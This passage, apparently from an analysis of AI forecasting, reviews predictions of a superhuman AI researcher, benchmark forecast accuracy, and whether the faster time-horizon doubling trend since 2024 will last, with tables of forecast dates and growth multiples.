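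They then shortened their timelines sharply. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
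| Straight-line extension of recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of staff's own productivity estimates | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date depends on how the model treats a single uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3-fold, which by similar arithmetic would put AI's contribution at about 1.2-fold. When a measurement this uncertain falls in a range to which a model gave less than 4% probability, the model may be wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. A forecaster should move towards the new figure without treating it as exact. Lifland and colleagues found that also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the predictions slower.

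Other forecasts came much closer, or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. Their one large miss was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour time horizon possible by August 2025, but models did not reach it by then.

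An older extrapolation missed by far more. The 3.4-month doubling time for training compute came from a five-year window and still led to a ten-thousandfold overestimate, so a long window does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

The recent underestimates are also less independent than they look. Cotra, Todd and the AI Futures Project all forecast the same two years of progress, so a single speed-up could make all their forecasts too low. The underestimates are good evidence that forecasters adjusted too slowly to that speed-up, but weak evidence about how often the faster of two candidate trends is right.

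### Will the faster trend last?

Even if a break is real, the new era's slope is useful for extrapolation only if the era lasts. In early 2026, some forecasters expected the era that began in 2024 to be short. They attributed its faster progress to reinforcement learning, which had used only a small share of training compute, so developers could for a while expand it much faster than their total budgets.

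Reinforcement learning compute can't grow faster than the total training budget indefinitely. Suppose it starts at 1% of the budget and grows fiftyfold a year, while the budget grows fivefold. It reaches 10% of the budget after one year and all of it after two. From then on it can grow only fivefold a year, so its growth rate on a log scale falls by almost 60%. If time horizons depend on the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, their growth should slow as well.

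On this account, the 2024 break would be followed by another in 2026 or 2027, when the doubling time would return to about seven months. The gains from the faster period would remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves time horizons about eleven times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. A forecaster who expects the slowdown should therefore apply the old slope from the new, higher level rather than return to the old trend line.

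The 2026 data give mixed evidence on the timing. The record time horizon rose by a factor of 2.25 in the roughly ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It then took more than nine months, until 20 November, to rise by the same factor again, from 12 hours to 27. The later period alone has a doubling time of about eight months, as the argument predicts.

That result is fragile because the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, the suite changed, and the release date of the 27-hour model is uncertain. Kinniment and colleagues fitted a doubling time of 3.6 months to more than two points, which shows no return to the old pace. But their fit covers both suites together, so it cannot isolate what happened after February.

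The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the change of suite. Its best score rose by 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 it rose another 12.5 points in at most 13 months, or at least 12 points a year. Growth may have slowed a little, but it stayed well above the 6 to 8 points a year of the earlier era. Anthropic's internal index accelerated over the same period. In Naam's comparison, however, time horizons on OpenAI's own work grew more slowly than the benchmark trends between June and October.

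Together, these results make a full return to the old pace by the end of 2026 unlikely, but they do not refute the mechanism. Reinforcement learning may already be contributing less while AI's help with research makes up the difference. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration is consistent with this, though the evidence for the estimate is redacted.

Help from AI with research would make the next era harder to extrapolate with a straight line. Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. The number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. Progress accelerates further if that contribution rises more quickly than needed, and slows if it stalls. A constant new slope falls between these outcomes and isn't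 necessarily the cautious choice.

A total can also grow faster for a while just because its parts grow at different rates. In Todd's spring figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If both companies kept growing at those rates, the total's growth rate would level off near tenfold a year. An index of the best available models can behave the same way when a fast-improving developer takes the lead.

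A forecaster can account for this by assuming that the faster era has a limited expected duration. Suppose the doubling time is now four months, down from seven, and each year there is a 50% chance that growth permanently returns to the old pace. The table shows how many times longer time horizons would become. The last column averages over the possible end dates on the log scale.

| Years ahead | Old pace throughout | Fast pace throughout | Fast pace that may end |
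|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 64 | 28 |
| 4 | 116 | 4,096 | 387 |

For a one-year forecast, the fast trend is still the better single guide. A four-year forecast is closer to the old pace, even though the forecaster is certain that growth is fast today. Short forecasts therefore depend most on whether the break was real, while long forecasts depend most on how long the new era lasts.

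If the era ends with the doubling time returning from four months to seven, the change will be just as hard to detect as the original speed-up. Noticing it would probably take about six models, released one per quarter.
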